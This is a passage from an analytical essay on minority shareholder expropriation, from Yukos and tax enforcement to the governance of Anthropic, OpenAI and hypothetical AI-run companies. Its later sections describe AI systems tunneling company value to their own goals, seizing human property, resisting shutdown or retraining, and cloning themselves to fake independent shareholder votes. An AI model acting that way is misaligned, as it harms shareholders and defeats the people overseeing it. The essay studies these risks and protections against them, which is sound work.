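A higher tax rate makes dividends less attractive and so increases diversion. Better enforcement raises k and reduces it. Suppose the company earns 100, the tax rate is 25% and k is 1. A controller with a 20% stake then diverts 85, the state collects less than 4 and the outsiders get 9. If stricter tax inspectors raise k to 4, the controller diverts about 21 and the state collects about 20. The outsiders then get about 47, even though the company pays about five times as much tax.

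*Theft and Taxes* (Desai, Dyck and Zingales, 2007) tested this idea in Russia, where tax enforcement became stricter after Vladimir Putin's election in 2000. The share prices of the companies that the authorities targeted rose, and the premium on their voting shares fell, apparently because investors expected insiders to take less. Desai and colleagues conclude that stronger enforcement can raise a company's market value even though the company pays more tax. The study measured share prices, so it doesn't show how much more money shareholders later received.

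### The state takes Yukos

Yukos changed course at about the same time. It published accounts under American standards, appointed foreign directors and paid dividends. Its market value rose from less than $1 billion in 1999 to more than $20 billion in 2003. Khodorkovsky also funded opposition parties and criticised official corruption.

Police arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos in unpaid taxes and penalties, partly because it had sold its oil through shell companies in low-tax regions. They froze much of its property, which made the bill harder to pay. In December 2004 the state auctioned off Yuganskneftegaz, the company's largest oil producer and one of the three subsidiaries whose outside shareholders had lost their votes in 1999. An unknown company won the auction, and state-owned Rosneft bought that company within days. Yukos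 was bankrupt by 2006 and had ceased to exist by the end of 2007, and its shareholders got nothing.

Tax inspectors strong enough to stop a controller's diversion could also take the whole company. In the model, the outsiders gain from a higher k only while something keeps the tax rate t well below 100%.

The shareholders then turned to foreign courts and arbitrators:

| Who claimed | Decision | What happened next |
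|---|---|---|
| Three companies linked to the controlling group, including a pension fund | About $50 billion from arbitrators in The Hague (2014) | A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016 and another restored it in 2020; the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025 |
| Yukos, on behalf of all its shareholders | About €1.9 billion from the European Court of Human Rights (2014) | Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that paying would violate the constitution |
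| A British fund and a group of Spanish funds with small stakes | About $3.5 million (2010) and $2 million (2012) from arbitrators | Swedish courts held that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction |

The arbitrators in The Hague cut their award by a quarter because the company's own tax arrangements had contributed to the loss. Russia refuses to pay, so the owners have to find Russian state property abroad that a court will let them seize.

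The controlling group had held its shares through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which let it claim under a treaty on energy investments. American investors could not do the same, because Russia had never ratified its investment treaty with the United States. The largest award therefore went to the group that had shut out its own minority shareholders in 1999, while small investors in Yukos recovered almost nothing.

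### Two kinds of weak institutions

*Unbundling Institutions* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2005) distinguishes *contracting institutions*, which help ordinary people enforce agreements with each other, from *property rights institutions*, which protect people from the government and powerful elites. Contracting institutions differ widely between countries. Enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and cost more than four times the average annual income, while in New Zealand it took 50 days and cost less than 12% of the average annual income.

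People can often work around weak contracting institutions. A lender can charge more interest, deal only with borrowers it knows, or ask for collateral that it can seize without a court. None of this helps much against somebody who controls the state, because a promise not to abuse that power is worthless if the person who made it decides whether to enforce it.

To separate the effects of property rights institutions and contracting institutions, Acemoglu and Johnson studied former European colonies. The colonial power largely determined a colony's legal system, and therefore how hard contracts are to enforce there today. Settlers' death rates and the size of the local population before colonisation influenced whether the colonisers set limits on those in power. Using these differences, Acemoglu and Johnson found that stronger property rights institutions led to much higher incomes, more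 investment and larger stock markets. After allowing for property rights, they found that contracting institutions made no clear difference to income, investment or lending, but countries where contracts were hard to enforce had less developed stock markets.

The stock market result matters most to minority shareholders, who can't adjust loan terms as lenders can and can do little except pay less for the shares. Even the milder weakness therefore hurts them more than it hurts lenders.

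The method has the same weak point as the studies of legal origins, since the colonial differences may also affect today's economies in other ways, and the economist David Albouy has disputed the figures on settlers' deaths. The preferred measure of property rights institutions covers limits on the head of government and largely ignores other elites, so it provides little direct evidence about private controllers. But a controller who can bribe a judge turns the milder problem into the worse one. Even if the outside shareholders of Yukos's subsidiaries had negotiated a more detailed contract, the same courts would have interpreted it.

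### What has held powerful controllers back

A rival about as strong as the controller can help small shareholders. In the model of Glaeser and colleagues, courts decide cases on their merits when the two sides are evenly matched. Two Russian tycoons, Vladimir Potanin and Oleg Deripaska, fought for years over the mining company Norilsk Nickel. In 2012 they agreed on how to run it, and a third tycoon, Roman Abramovich, bought a stake to keep the peace. The agreement included large dividends, which suited owners who did not trust each other because each received a fixed share. Small shareholders received their share too.

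Rivals can also settle at the company's expense. Vanderbilt ended his fight with the Erie Railroad's managers after they agreed to buy back many of his shares with the railroad's money, so the other shareholders bore the cost.

Dependence on foreign money has restrained some controllers. In 1997 the British oil company BP paid $571 million for 10% of Sidanco, a Russian oil company. A rival, TNK, then used bankruptcy proceedings in local courts to get Sidanco's best oil producer cheaply. TNK wanted about $500 million in loan guarantees from an American government bank. After the US government held these up in December 1999, TNK agreed to give the producer back. Yukos's better behaviour after 1999 fits the same pattern. Khodorkovsky wanted Western investors, and he was discussing the sale of a large stake to an American oil company when police arrested him.

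But BP was a large company with powerful friends. In 2013 Rosneft bought BP's joint venture with TNK's owners for about $55 billion. It at first offered nothing to the small shareholders of the venture's listed subsidiary, and later offered them much less than it had paid the large owners. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it stopped investors from countries it considered unfriendly from selling their Russian shares freely, and sent their dividends to restricted accounts. Foreign investors lost what influence they had once the war mattered more to Russia's leaders than foreign money.

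Divisions among the powerful have sometimes led to stronger institutions. Politicians who may lose the next election have a reason to want independent courts, whose protection they may need later. Glaeser and colleagues credit the strength of American democracy for the reforms that followed the age of Gould and Vanderbilt. Presidents from Theodore Roosevelt to Franklin Roosevelt used competition law, securities law and taxation to limit the power of big business, without a revolution.

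Russia's tycoons were also divided in the 1990s, and fought each other in the courts and through their television stations. Glaeser and colleagues, writing before Khodorkovsky's arrest, noted that Putin had greatly weakened the tycoons' political influence, and left open whether this would help the country in the long run. The Yukos case suggests he mainly moved the power to override courts from the tycoons to the state.

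Korea falls somewhere in between. In 2015 the state pension fund cast the deciding votes for a merger that strengthened Lee Jae-yong's control of the Samsung group, although some outside shareholders objected that the terms were unfair to them. Mass protests over a corruption scandal then helped remove the president, and courts sent Lee to prison for bribery. A later president pardoned him in 2022 on the grounds that the economy needed him.

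## Humans as shareholders of AI-run companies

The controllers described so far were people or governments. If AI systems make a company's decisions, who could take value from whom depends on whose instructions the systems follow and whether the systems own anything.

### Three cases

In the first case, AI systems manage a company for a human controller. A founder with most of the votes might replace the accountants, lawyers and most of the managers with software that follows instructions. This is the familiar conflict between a controller and minority shareholders, but the founder could tunnel more easily. Today, a controller who has the company overpay a supplier they own needs accountants and managers to go along with it, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. Software that follows instructions would do neither, so the cost of diversion, k, would fall.

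In the second case, AI systems have practical control but no shares. Humans own the whole company and have all the votes, but they approve whatever the systems recommend because they can't check it. The systems could then take value from every shareholder, including the largest, by spending the company's money on their own goals, such as extra computing power or contracts that favour companies run by copies of the same model. This begins as a conflict between managers and owners, and becomes one between a controller and minority shareholders once the owners' votes no longer constrain the systems. A company can move from the first case into the second without any formal change if its founder loses the ability to check the systems' work.

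In the third case, AI systems legally own shares. An AI system with most of the votes could tunnel a company's wealth to itself at the expense of human minority shareholders, as a controlling family can, though it would have some reason to pay dividends because it would receive them too. AI systems could also own entire companies in which humans have no shares. Human shareholders would lose nothing they already had, but they would get no part of those companies' growth.

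### What company law allows

The third case is not directly possible under current law. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own shares or money. Delaware requires every director to be a human. Britain lets one company serve as a director of another, but every company needs at least one human director. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI legal personhood.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested a way around this, using the American limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can write most of its rules themselves. A person sets up an LLC, writes an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only owner, leaving the program in control of the LLC and its property. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no owner for some time, often 90 days, so Bayern also considers two LLCs that own each other and have no outside owner.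 Other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept such arrangements.

The law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expect a more gradual change. In ECGI's *Self-Driving Corporations?*, a summary of their essay, they argue that current AI assists directors and does not replace them. Software may first run "self-driving subsidiaries" that each do one narrow job, and later whole companies. They are mainly concerned about harm to outsiders and propose two remedies. Regulators could assess the software in advance, make the company pay for any harm it does, and require insurance, or shareholders could be liable without limit, in proportion to their stakes.

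The second remedy would be a big change for passive owners, who today can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $3 trillion more damage than it could pay for, someone with $10,000 of its shares would lose them and owe another $30,000, even though they could not have prevented the damage. Insurance may not cover the worst cases. International Business Times reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* that the AI developer Anthropic has told investors it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe. Armour and Eidenmüller warn that countries competing to attract companies could weaken any such rules.

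### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

These are the company's own figures, from a document written to sell its shares, and the company sells the software in question. They cover one kind of work at a company that probably uses AI more than most. More code is not necessarily more value, and Anthropic's revenue per employee rose less than fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The figures also don't show who decides what to build. JPMorgan's voting system doesn't show that AI makes the decisions either, since it recommends votes to portfolio managers. So there is good evidence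 that AI systems do much of the work in some jobs, but little evidence that they run companies.

Competition may also push companies to hand decisions to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, as Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

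| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, now four of seven directors | None |
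| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | None |

Each founder also owns about 3.2% of the Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with Class F, this gives the seven founders about 61% of the general votes. They hold only about 9% to 13% of the cash-flow rights, depending on whether one counts unissued shares.

This gap can grow much wider. Mint reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing a say in the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would hold about 0.25% of the cash-flow rights and still have half of the general votes. By the formula for a controller's choice of projects, a private gain of 5 could then justify a loss of about 2,000. The formula overstates the danger here because it assumes full control, while the founders elect only a minority of the board. They have also made non-binding pledges to give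 away 80% of their shares, so the rule may exist mainly to allow donations.

The trust can choose most of the company's directors but has no claim on its profits, much like an AI system that runs a company without owning any of it. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they gain nothing from paying or withholding dividends. Their job is to serve the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

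It is less clear who would make the trustees do that job. Before the listing, the company and large long-term shareholders could sue them. But shareholders probably would not sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Mowshowitz writes that founders and employees, acting together, can also overrule the trust.

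The founders' extra votes end when enough founders leave, not after a fixed time. If their joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Public shareholders would have more influence over the seats the trust doesn't fill, but it would take them longer to use it.

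Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company has warned it may delay or give up profitable opportunities for this reason. Shareholders would then earn less, though this would not be tunneling because nobody takes the money. American courts rarely second-guess how directors strike this balance.

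The more ordinary risk is self-dealing with suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and several of the suppliers are also shareholders. If all these contracts were overpriced by 1%, Anthropic would overpay by about $9 billion. There is no evidence that they are overpriced, and the suppliers' Class N shares carry no votes, but no outsider could easily check the prices.

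### What OpenAI's investors hold

OpenAI is still private, but it had submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents by June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks it will be ready to list in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed in Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

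OpenAI was a nonprofit that raised money from early investors through subsidiaries. It capped their profits at up to 100 times their investment and told them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". In October 2025 it turned its main business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. Later share issues will have changed these percentages. OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions.

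Venture investors usually get stronger protection. They normally receive preferred shares, board seats and often the power to veto important decisions (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). OpenAI's terms may change again. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement to make a listing easier.

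OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that the power to choose a company's board does not always bring control of the company. The nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. *Amoral Drift* attributes the reversal to the power of employees and suppliers who expected a share of the profits. They overruled the board without having the votes to replace it. An AI system could have similar leverage if the company could not operate without it, even if the directors had the legal right to turn it off.

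### Tunneling between AI-run companies

Most ways to take value out of a company would work as they do now, but three would become harder to police.

Skewed prices would be harder to find among very many deals. Suppose a company makes a million purchases a day for about 1,000 each and pays 1% too much on average. It loses about 10 million a day but only about 10 on each purchase, so no single deal is worth a lawsuit, and minority shareholders can't vote on a million deals a day.

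Large numbers also help auditors, however. If honest prices vary by about 20% around a fair benchmark, the average of n randomly chosen purchases has a standard error of

20% / √n

A sample of 1,600 purchases therefore has a standard error of half a percentage point, which is usually small enough to detect a 1% overcharge. But, as with the test on Indian business groups, the benchmark could be skewed if the same AI model set prices at most of the suppliers.

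A controller can also start a new company without giving the old shareholders a stake in it. In a normal spin-off, shareholders receive shares in the new company in proportion to their holdings. An AI system could instead copy a company's software and knowledge into a new firm and send the best new customers there. The Peronnet family had to buy land and build a warehouse, but copying software takes nothing out of the old company, so its accounts would show no loss. In the earlier valuation example, a share was worth 250 if dividends grew by 6% a year and 100 if they didn't. Shareholders who lost only the growth would lose 60% of the value of their shares, although this year's dividend would be the same.

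New shares would also be harder to price. Anthropic's first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offering price. On about 980 million shares, the difference was roughly $28 billion, which existing owners in effect gave to the buyers. This was not necessarily a mistake, because banks often set the price low to make sure an offering sells. But an offering price can be far from what buyers will pay, even when many experts have studied the company. Human directors would find it even harder to judge the price an AI system proposed for selling new shares to another AI-run company.

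Owners who spend all their dividends could not afford to buy new shares, so they would need tradable rights like Bulgaria's and several independent buyers to bid for those rights.

### Growth that index funds miss

Human shareholders could fall behind even if nobody cheated them. The essay that doubted investors' power over managers also compares human shareholders to Europe's landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully. Most of the growth went to factories and railways, and much of it to people who had started with little.

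The essay argues that the same could happen with AI. New kinds of capital, such as computing power and AI systems themselves, may earn far more than what people own today. Index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, and no fund can own every start-up. Some new firms will grow from their own profits and never sell shares to outsiders.

Owners could still capture all the growth if they could charge each new firm the most it could afford for the use of their capital. Landlords came close to this with tenant farmers, because everybody knew roughly what a field would yield. They could not do it with factory owners, who knew much more than landlords about what a factory would earn. Investors would be at a similar disadvantage with AI-run firms.

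The essay concludes that the original owners' share of the economy shrinks each time new firms replace old ones. Suppose the economy grows by a factor G in each such round, and a fraction L of all wealth goes to newcomers. If the original owners reinvest everything, n rounds multiply their wealth by

(G × (1 − L))ⁿ

If they start with the whole economy and it doubles in each round, the results after ten rounds are:

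| Lost to newcomers in each round | Share of the economy left | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | The same |
| 60% | 0.01% | One-tenth |

Owners become poorer in absolute terms only if L is greater than 1 − 1/G. According to the essay, people might live far better than today even as their share of the economy falls towards zero. The size of their share still matters for things that don't grow with the economy, such as land and political influence.

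Anthropic's history partly fits the argument. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, before the public could buy its shares. But index investors shared in some of this growth through Amazon and Google, which each owned stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Anthropic could also join the Nasdaq-100 index after only 15 trading days. Index holders may therefore get a good part of a newcomer's growth when large listed companies finance it, but much less when it finances itself.

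Readers of the essay disagreed about the history. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their fortunes, and that many lost theirs to revolutions and land reforms. Another reader suspected that land still matters a great deal, especially in cities. Nobody gave data on what happened to the typical landowning family, so the comparison remains an intuition.

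A stronger reply is that people would know as much as the managers of AI-run firms if they had AI agents that reliably served them and were as capable as the other AI systems. Aristocrats with half of the capital would have been in a similar position if half of the industrialists and workers had also been devoted to enriching them. These agents could examine a million small deals, judge the price of new shares and start new firms on their owners' behalf.

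This reply works only if the agents serve the shareholders. Agents that served the founder or the company that built them would recreate the first of the three cases. Small shareholders would also need agents about as good as the controller's. Even an excellent agent could not buy shares in a firm that sells none. It could only start a competitor, which takes capital and access to computing power.

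The essay's own remedy is to prevent AI systems that pursue long-term goals independently of people, which it claims companies have little economic reason to build. One reader objected that companies will build them quickly because agents, like employees, are more valuable if they can work steadily towards a distant goal. Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI suggests that the commercial pressure is real, though such systems could still work under human direction.

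## What could make AI controllers pay human shareholders

Human controllers leave money for other shareholders mostly because they have a stake in the profits, want to sell more shares, or fear enforcement. An AI system running a company might own none of it, need no outside money, and have no property a court could take. Some writers think AI systems would still have a reason to leave human owners alone if they could own property themselves.

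### Why AI systems might respect human property

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would look safe afterwards, so people everywhere would work and invest less. His main example is Soviet Russia, which seized industry and farm produce between 1918 and 1921. He puts the fall in industrial output at 80%, though Russia was also fighting a civil war.

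Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, applies this to AI systems that own property under the same laws as people. If strong AI systems seized what humans own, weaker ones would fear that they were next. The argument doesn't require AI systems to care about humans. A system that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy them, and might prefer that to a risky war. The argument also doesn't require humans to work, so it covers people who live entirely on dividends.

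A simple sum shows what the argument depends on. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AI systems strong enough to take it own a share s. The seizure frightens everyone else, and all wealth loses a fraction x of its value. The takers gain if

(s + h)(1 − x) > s

which can be rearranged as

x < h / (s + h)

| Humans' share of wealth | Takers' share of wealth | Seizure pays if it destroys less than |
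|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% |

A collapse like Russia's would make seizure unprofitable in every row. Controllers also have less to gain from seizing human wealth as humans' share of total wealth shrinks. Most of the disagreement is about x.

Assadi accepts that x could be close to zero if one AI system became so powerful that it needed nobody else. Around the start of 2026, he put the chance of the sudden self-improvement that could produce such a system at only 5% to 10%, because its supply of chips would be fixed while it improved and it would have to generate its own data. AI systems have since written much of Anthropic's code, but this saves research labour, not the chips and data that he expects to run short.

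Assadi's other main exception is AI systems that coordinate almost perfectly, since they would not need property rules to cooperate. He doubts that AI systems could coordinate this well, because even fully rational parties hide information from each other and cannot bind their future selves. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

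### Whether AI systems could single humans out

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objects that AI systems could choose to take property only from those who produce nothing. An AI system that did useful work would see that it differed from the humans being targeted and would not worry about its own property. That would make x small in the sum above.

Assadi replies that every AI system may one day become obsolete. It would then be a wealthy owner who produces nothing, so it has reason to oppose a rule that takes property from such owners. This argument works only if AI progress continues after humans stop working and AI systems care what happens to their savings once nobody needs their labour.

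Filan points out that AI progress might end, leaving a group of systems that nothing could replace. Assadi thinks even those systems would probably employ weaker ones, which could strike, demand higher pay or destroy the computers they run on. But Filan notes that the strong systems could take over those computers and run copies of themselves on them. The conquerors of Alaska could not use the land to copy themselves, so the temptation to seize property would be greater for AI systems.

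Filan also worries about a chain reaction, because property rights are hard to restore after someone breaks them. He imagines that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of taking human property at some point. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 100 systems and 92% with 500. Assadi answers that the other systems might police any that try this, to protect the arrangement.

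Assadi also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Spain gave the Aztec royal family noble titles, and some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948. After the Mongols conquered China, an adviser persuaded them to tax its farmers instead of killing them. These people were useful to their conquerors because the farmers paid taxes and the nobles helped to govern, but passive shareholders do neither.

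His best present-day example is that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man could never understand how Amazon works. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the man.

Assadi guesses that the risk of human extinction or slavery would be 5% to 10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These estimates don't cover whether AI controllers would pay dividends to human shareholders.

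### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to own property, but they rely on trade. Under today's law, a developer owns its AI system and will want to switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ. The system then has reason to resist, and each side does better by striking first.

In a made-up example, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If peace also allows trade worth another 5 to each side, both get 8 when both keep the peace. A side that expects peace then does better by keeping it, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

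Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be switched off would not be enough, because it would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense, and humans could withdraw it later. Contracts make both sides better off. Humans might provide computing power, for example, in return for a cure for cancer. AI systems would also need rights to own property and to sue, or they could not keep what they earned. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

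Trade requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans will have something to offer for longer than many people think, even if AI systems become better at every task. Suppose an AI system's computing time earns $500 an hour in research, and a repair would take it six minutes. Doing the repair itself would lose it $50 of research, so it would save money by paying a human $40 to do it, however slowly. But this works only while computing power is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on.

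It also does little for shareholders as such. Someone who lives on dividends has already handed over their money and has nothing more to sell. An AI-run company could pay human electricians promptly and still never pay a dividend.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that because humans now own nearly all the computers, factories and power plants, AI-run firms could grow faster by leasing these than by building their own. Firms that stayed within the law would then outcompete those that left it. He compares human owners to American retirees, who receive about a fifth of the income of a worker on a six-figure salary. Workers pay because obeying the law is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw, though they might not if they had to give up 99% of their income.

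But retirees can vote, and most workers expect to retire. The human advantage in factories and computers would also shrink as AI systems acquired their own. That advantage could protect shareholders during a transition, and for longer if they used it early to obtain protections that are hard to remove.

A reader of the online post *AI rights for human safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Assadi expects them to own most property in any case, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings.

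### Taking that alarms nobody

Assadi's argument is stronger against open seizure than against tunneling, which leaves property law in place and is hard to detect. Even in Brazil, investors responded to tunneling by paying less for shares, and they did not give up on property. If the AI systems in the table's second row took only a fifth of what humans own, they would still gain as long as the loss of confidence destroyed less than about 9% of all wealth. The skewed prices that tunneling causes might destroy hardly any.

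AI systems that held minority stakes in each other's companies would have reason to support general rules against tunneling, and those rules might also benefit human shareholders. But large owners can make private deals that exclude small ones, as they did when Rosneft bought BP's Russian venture.

Assadi accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, though not necessarily just. His example is President Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native American tribes to adopt intensive farming and then give up most of their land in exchange for tools and training. He thinks Andrew Jackson's later seizure of Cherokee land was irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. Jefferson's plan resembles a freeze-out, in which the weaker owners receive something but the stronger side sets the terms.

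Owners can also give up their shares voluntarily. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, treats the idea that AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies as a failure of imagination. Some commenters on the essay add that human minds are easy to scam and that anyone so rich would attract many attempts. An AI system might legally persuade people to sell cheaply, sign away their votes or accept weaker rules. If AI buyers acquired 2% of humans' remaining shares each year and none came back, humans would lose half their shares in about 34 years.

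Trammell and Ho note that a universal basic capital scheme might limit people's right to sell their assets. This would slow such losses, but it would also stop people from selling shares in a company whose controller was looting it.

### When it pays to give an AI system a stake

The first restraint on human controllers, a stake in the profits, is one that humans could give to an AI system. The cost is that the shares come out of their own holdings. In the diversion model, a controller with a stake a takes a share (1 − a)/k of the profit, where k is the cost of diversion. If humans own the rest of a company that earns 100, they receive

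100 × (1 − a) × (1 − (1 − a)/k)

This is largest when a = 1 − k/2, or when a is zero if k is 2 or more.

| Cost of diversion (k) | Humans receive if the AI system owns nothing | Best stake to give it | Humans then receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | None | 75 |
| 2 | 50 | None | 50 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 25% | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 60% | 20 |

Humans do better to keep all the shares when enforcement is good, but they gain by giving the AI system a large part of the company when enforcement is bad. This assumes that the AI system wants money as a human controller does, because a stake would not restrain a system that wanted something dividends could not buy.

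Assadi suggests a compromise in which an AI system would earn wages and own part of itself, while its developer would keep part of the equity. The developer's investors could then become minority shareholders in the AI system. He also thinks property rights would encourage companies to build systems that willingly repay their training costs. Filan replies that a developer able to build such systems could train them to behave well in general, which would make the property rights much less important. Assadi answers that the values of later systems may drift, and that property rights would protect people if this happens.

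The second restraint, the need for new money, does not apply to a company that finances itself. Humans who own land or power plants that the company needs could still refuse to deal with it, as Patel's argument implies, but most small shareholders own no such assets.

The third restraint is fear of an enforcer. Salib and Goldstein argue that penalties hardly deter an AI system that already expects its owner to switch it off. Once it owns property and can pursue its own goals, a fine takes away something it values. This deterrent effect is the strongest reason for shareholders to want AI systems to have property rights. But that property would also help an AI system pay to weaken the courts, as some human controllers have done.

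### Which protections would still work

The answer depends on whether the AI systems follow a human controller, control the company without owning shares, or own the controlling shares themselves.

| Protection | AI systems follow a human controller | AI systems control but own no shares | AI systems own the controlling shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Works, but false records become cheaper to make | Fails unless outsiders can check the raw records | Fails unless outsiders can check the raw records |
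| Minority vote | Works if a court enforces it | Humans already have every vote, so it adds little without better information | Works if the controller can't disguise its own votes |
| Fairness review | Works where courts are strong | Can cancel a deal, but the AI system has no money to repay | Works if courts can reach the AI system's property |
| Bonding | Works while the controller has something to lose | Weak unless the enforcer controls something the system needs | Works if the system puts up enough of its own property |
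| Reputation | Works while the controller needs investors | Possibly strong, if owners can replace the system | Works if the system can't change its identity |

**Disclosure.** The fake purchases at the Chinese company Hanchuan had all the right paperwork, and AI systems could produce any amount of it. Shareholders would need auditors to compare a company's records with those of its banks, suppliers and customers.

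The auditors would probably have to be AI systems too, because people could not check a million deals a day. They would have to work for the shareholders, who should choose and pay them. They should also come from a different developer than the company's own systems. If each auditor catches four out of five skewed deals, two auditors whose mistakes are unrelated would miss only one skewed deal in 25, but two copies of the same model might miss the same one in five.

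Assadi's doubts about treaty bots also apply here. A more capable party could hide a weakness in the auditor while helping to build it, and a less capable party might be unable to find that weakness. Human shareholders would be the less capable party, so they would have to rely on independent experts or competing AI systems to test the auditor.

In Israel, a controller's pay stopped by default if it was not approved in time. A similar default would suit AI-run companies: minority shareholders could vote each year on a limit for dealings with related companies, and a company without an approved limit would have to stop those dealings.

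If AI systems owned the controlling shares, the law would need to decide which other votes were independent. A controller could let copies of itself hold shares under different names. Human shareholders might also let an AI adviser vote for them, and the adviser could be the same model as the controller. Minority shareholders would then seem to approve deals that no independent person or system had examined.

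**Fairness review.** A human controller who uses AI systems remains liable, so a court can review a deal as it does today. The judge would need independent help to value a business that AI systems understood much better than the judge did. Neither Delaware's nor China's rules on controllers would apply to an AI system that owned no shares. A court could still cancel a deal or order the company to replace the AI system, but by then the money might have gone to other AI-run firms.

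**Bonding.** An AI system that owned property could leave a deposit with an enforcer outside its influence and lose it if caught cheating shareholders. If the system could gain 100 by cheating and keep the money even if caught, and the enforcer would catch it half the time, deterring it would take a deposit worth more than 200 to the system. A system without property could not leave a deposit, but it would need electricity and computing power, and an enforcer that controlled these could threaten to cut them off.

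Reputation could restrain some AI systems more than it restrains people. If one model ran 1,000 companies and shareholders caught it cheating at one, the other 999 might replace it too. This threat works only if a good replacement exists and the companies can operate during the change. A model that expected to lose its customers soon could also cheat at all 1,000 companies at once.

An AI system that owned companies might be very patient, since it would not grow old, and patience makes a good reputation more valuable. But it might also be able to escape a bad reputation by moving its assets to a new company run by a copy of itself. Shareholders would need a reliable record of which AI system controlled each company.

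### Adding control to ownership

Several proposals would give ordinary shareholders more power than a vote and a right to sue. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more listed companies develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. The companies could spread their data centres over several countries. If politicians and rich people in many places owned shares, they would have reason to defend the companies' property rights.

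He compares this with a project owned by the American state, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. Share ownership is also very unequal, with an estimated Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, but he puts the coefficient for the national project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

Bostrom's model protects investors mainly from governments like the one that destroyed Yukos. It protects them less from controllers like those who had earlier diluted the shareholders of Yukos's subsidiaries. In one illustration, founders and other key parties receive shares with 1,000 votes each. If all other shares had one vote, about 0.1% of the shares would carry a majority. By the formula for a controller's choice of projects, a controller with that stake could accept a company loss of nearly 5,000 for a private gain of 5. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative, and that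 votes and profits should ideally both be widely spread.

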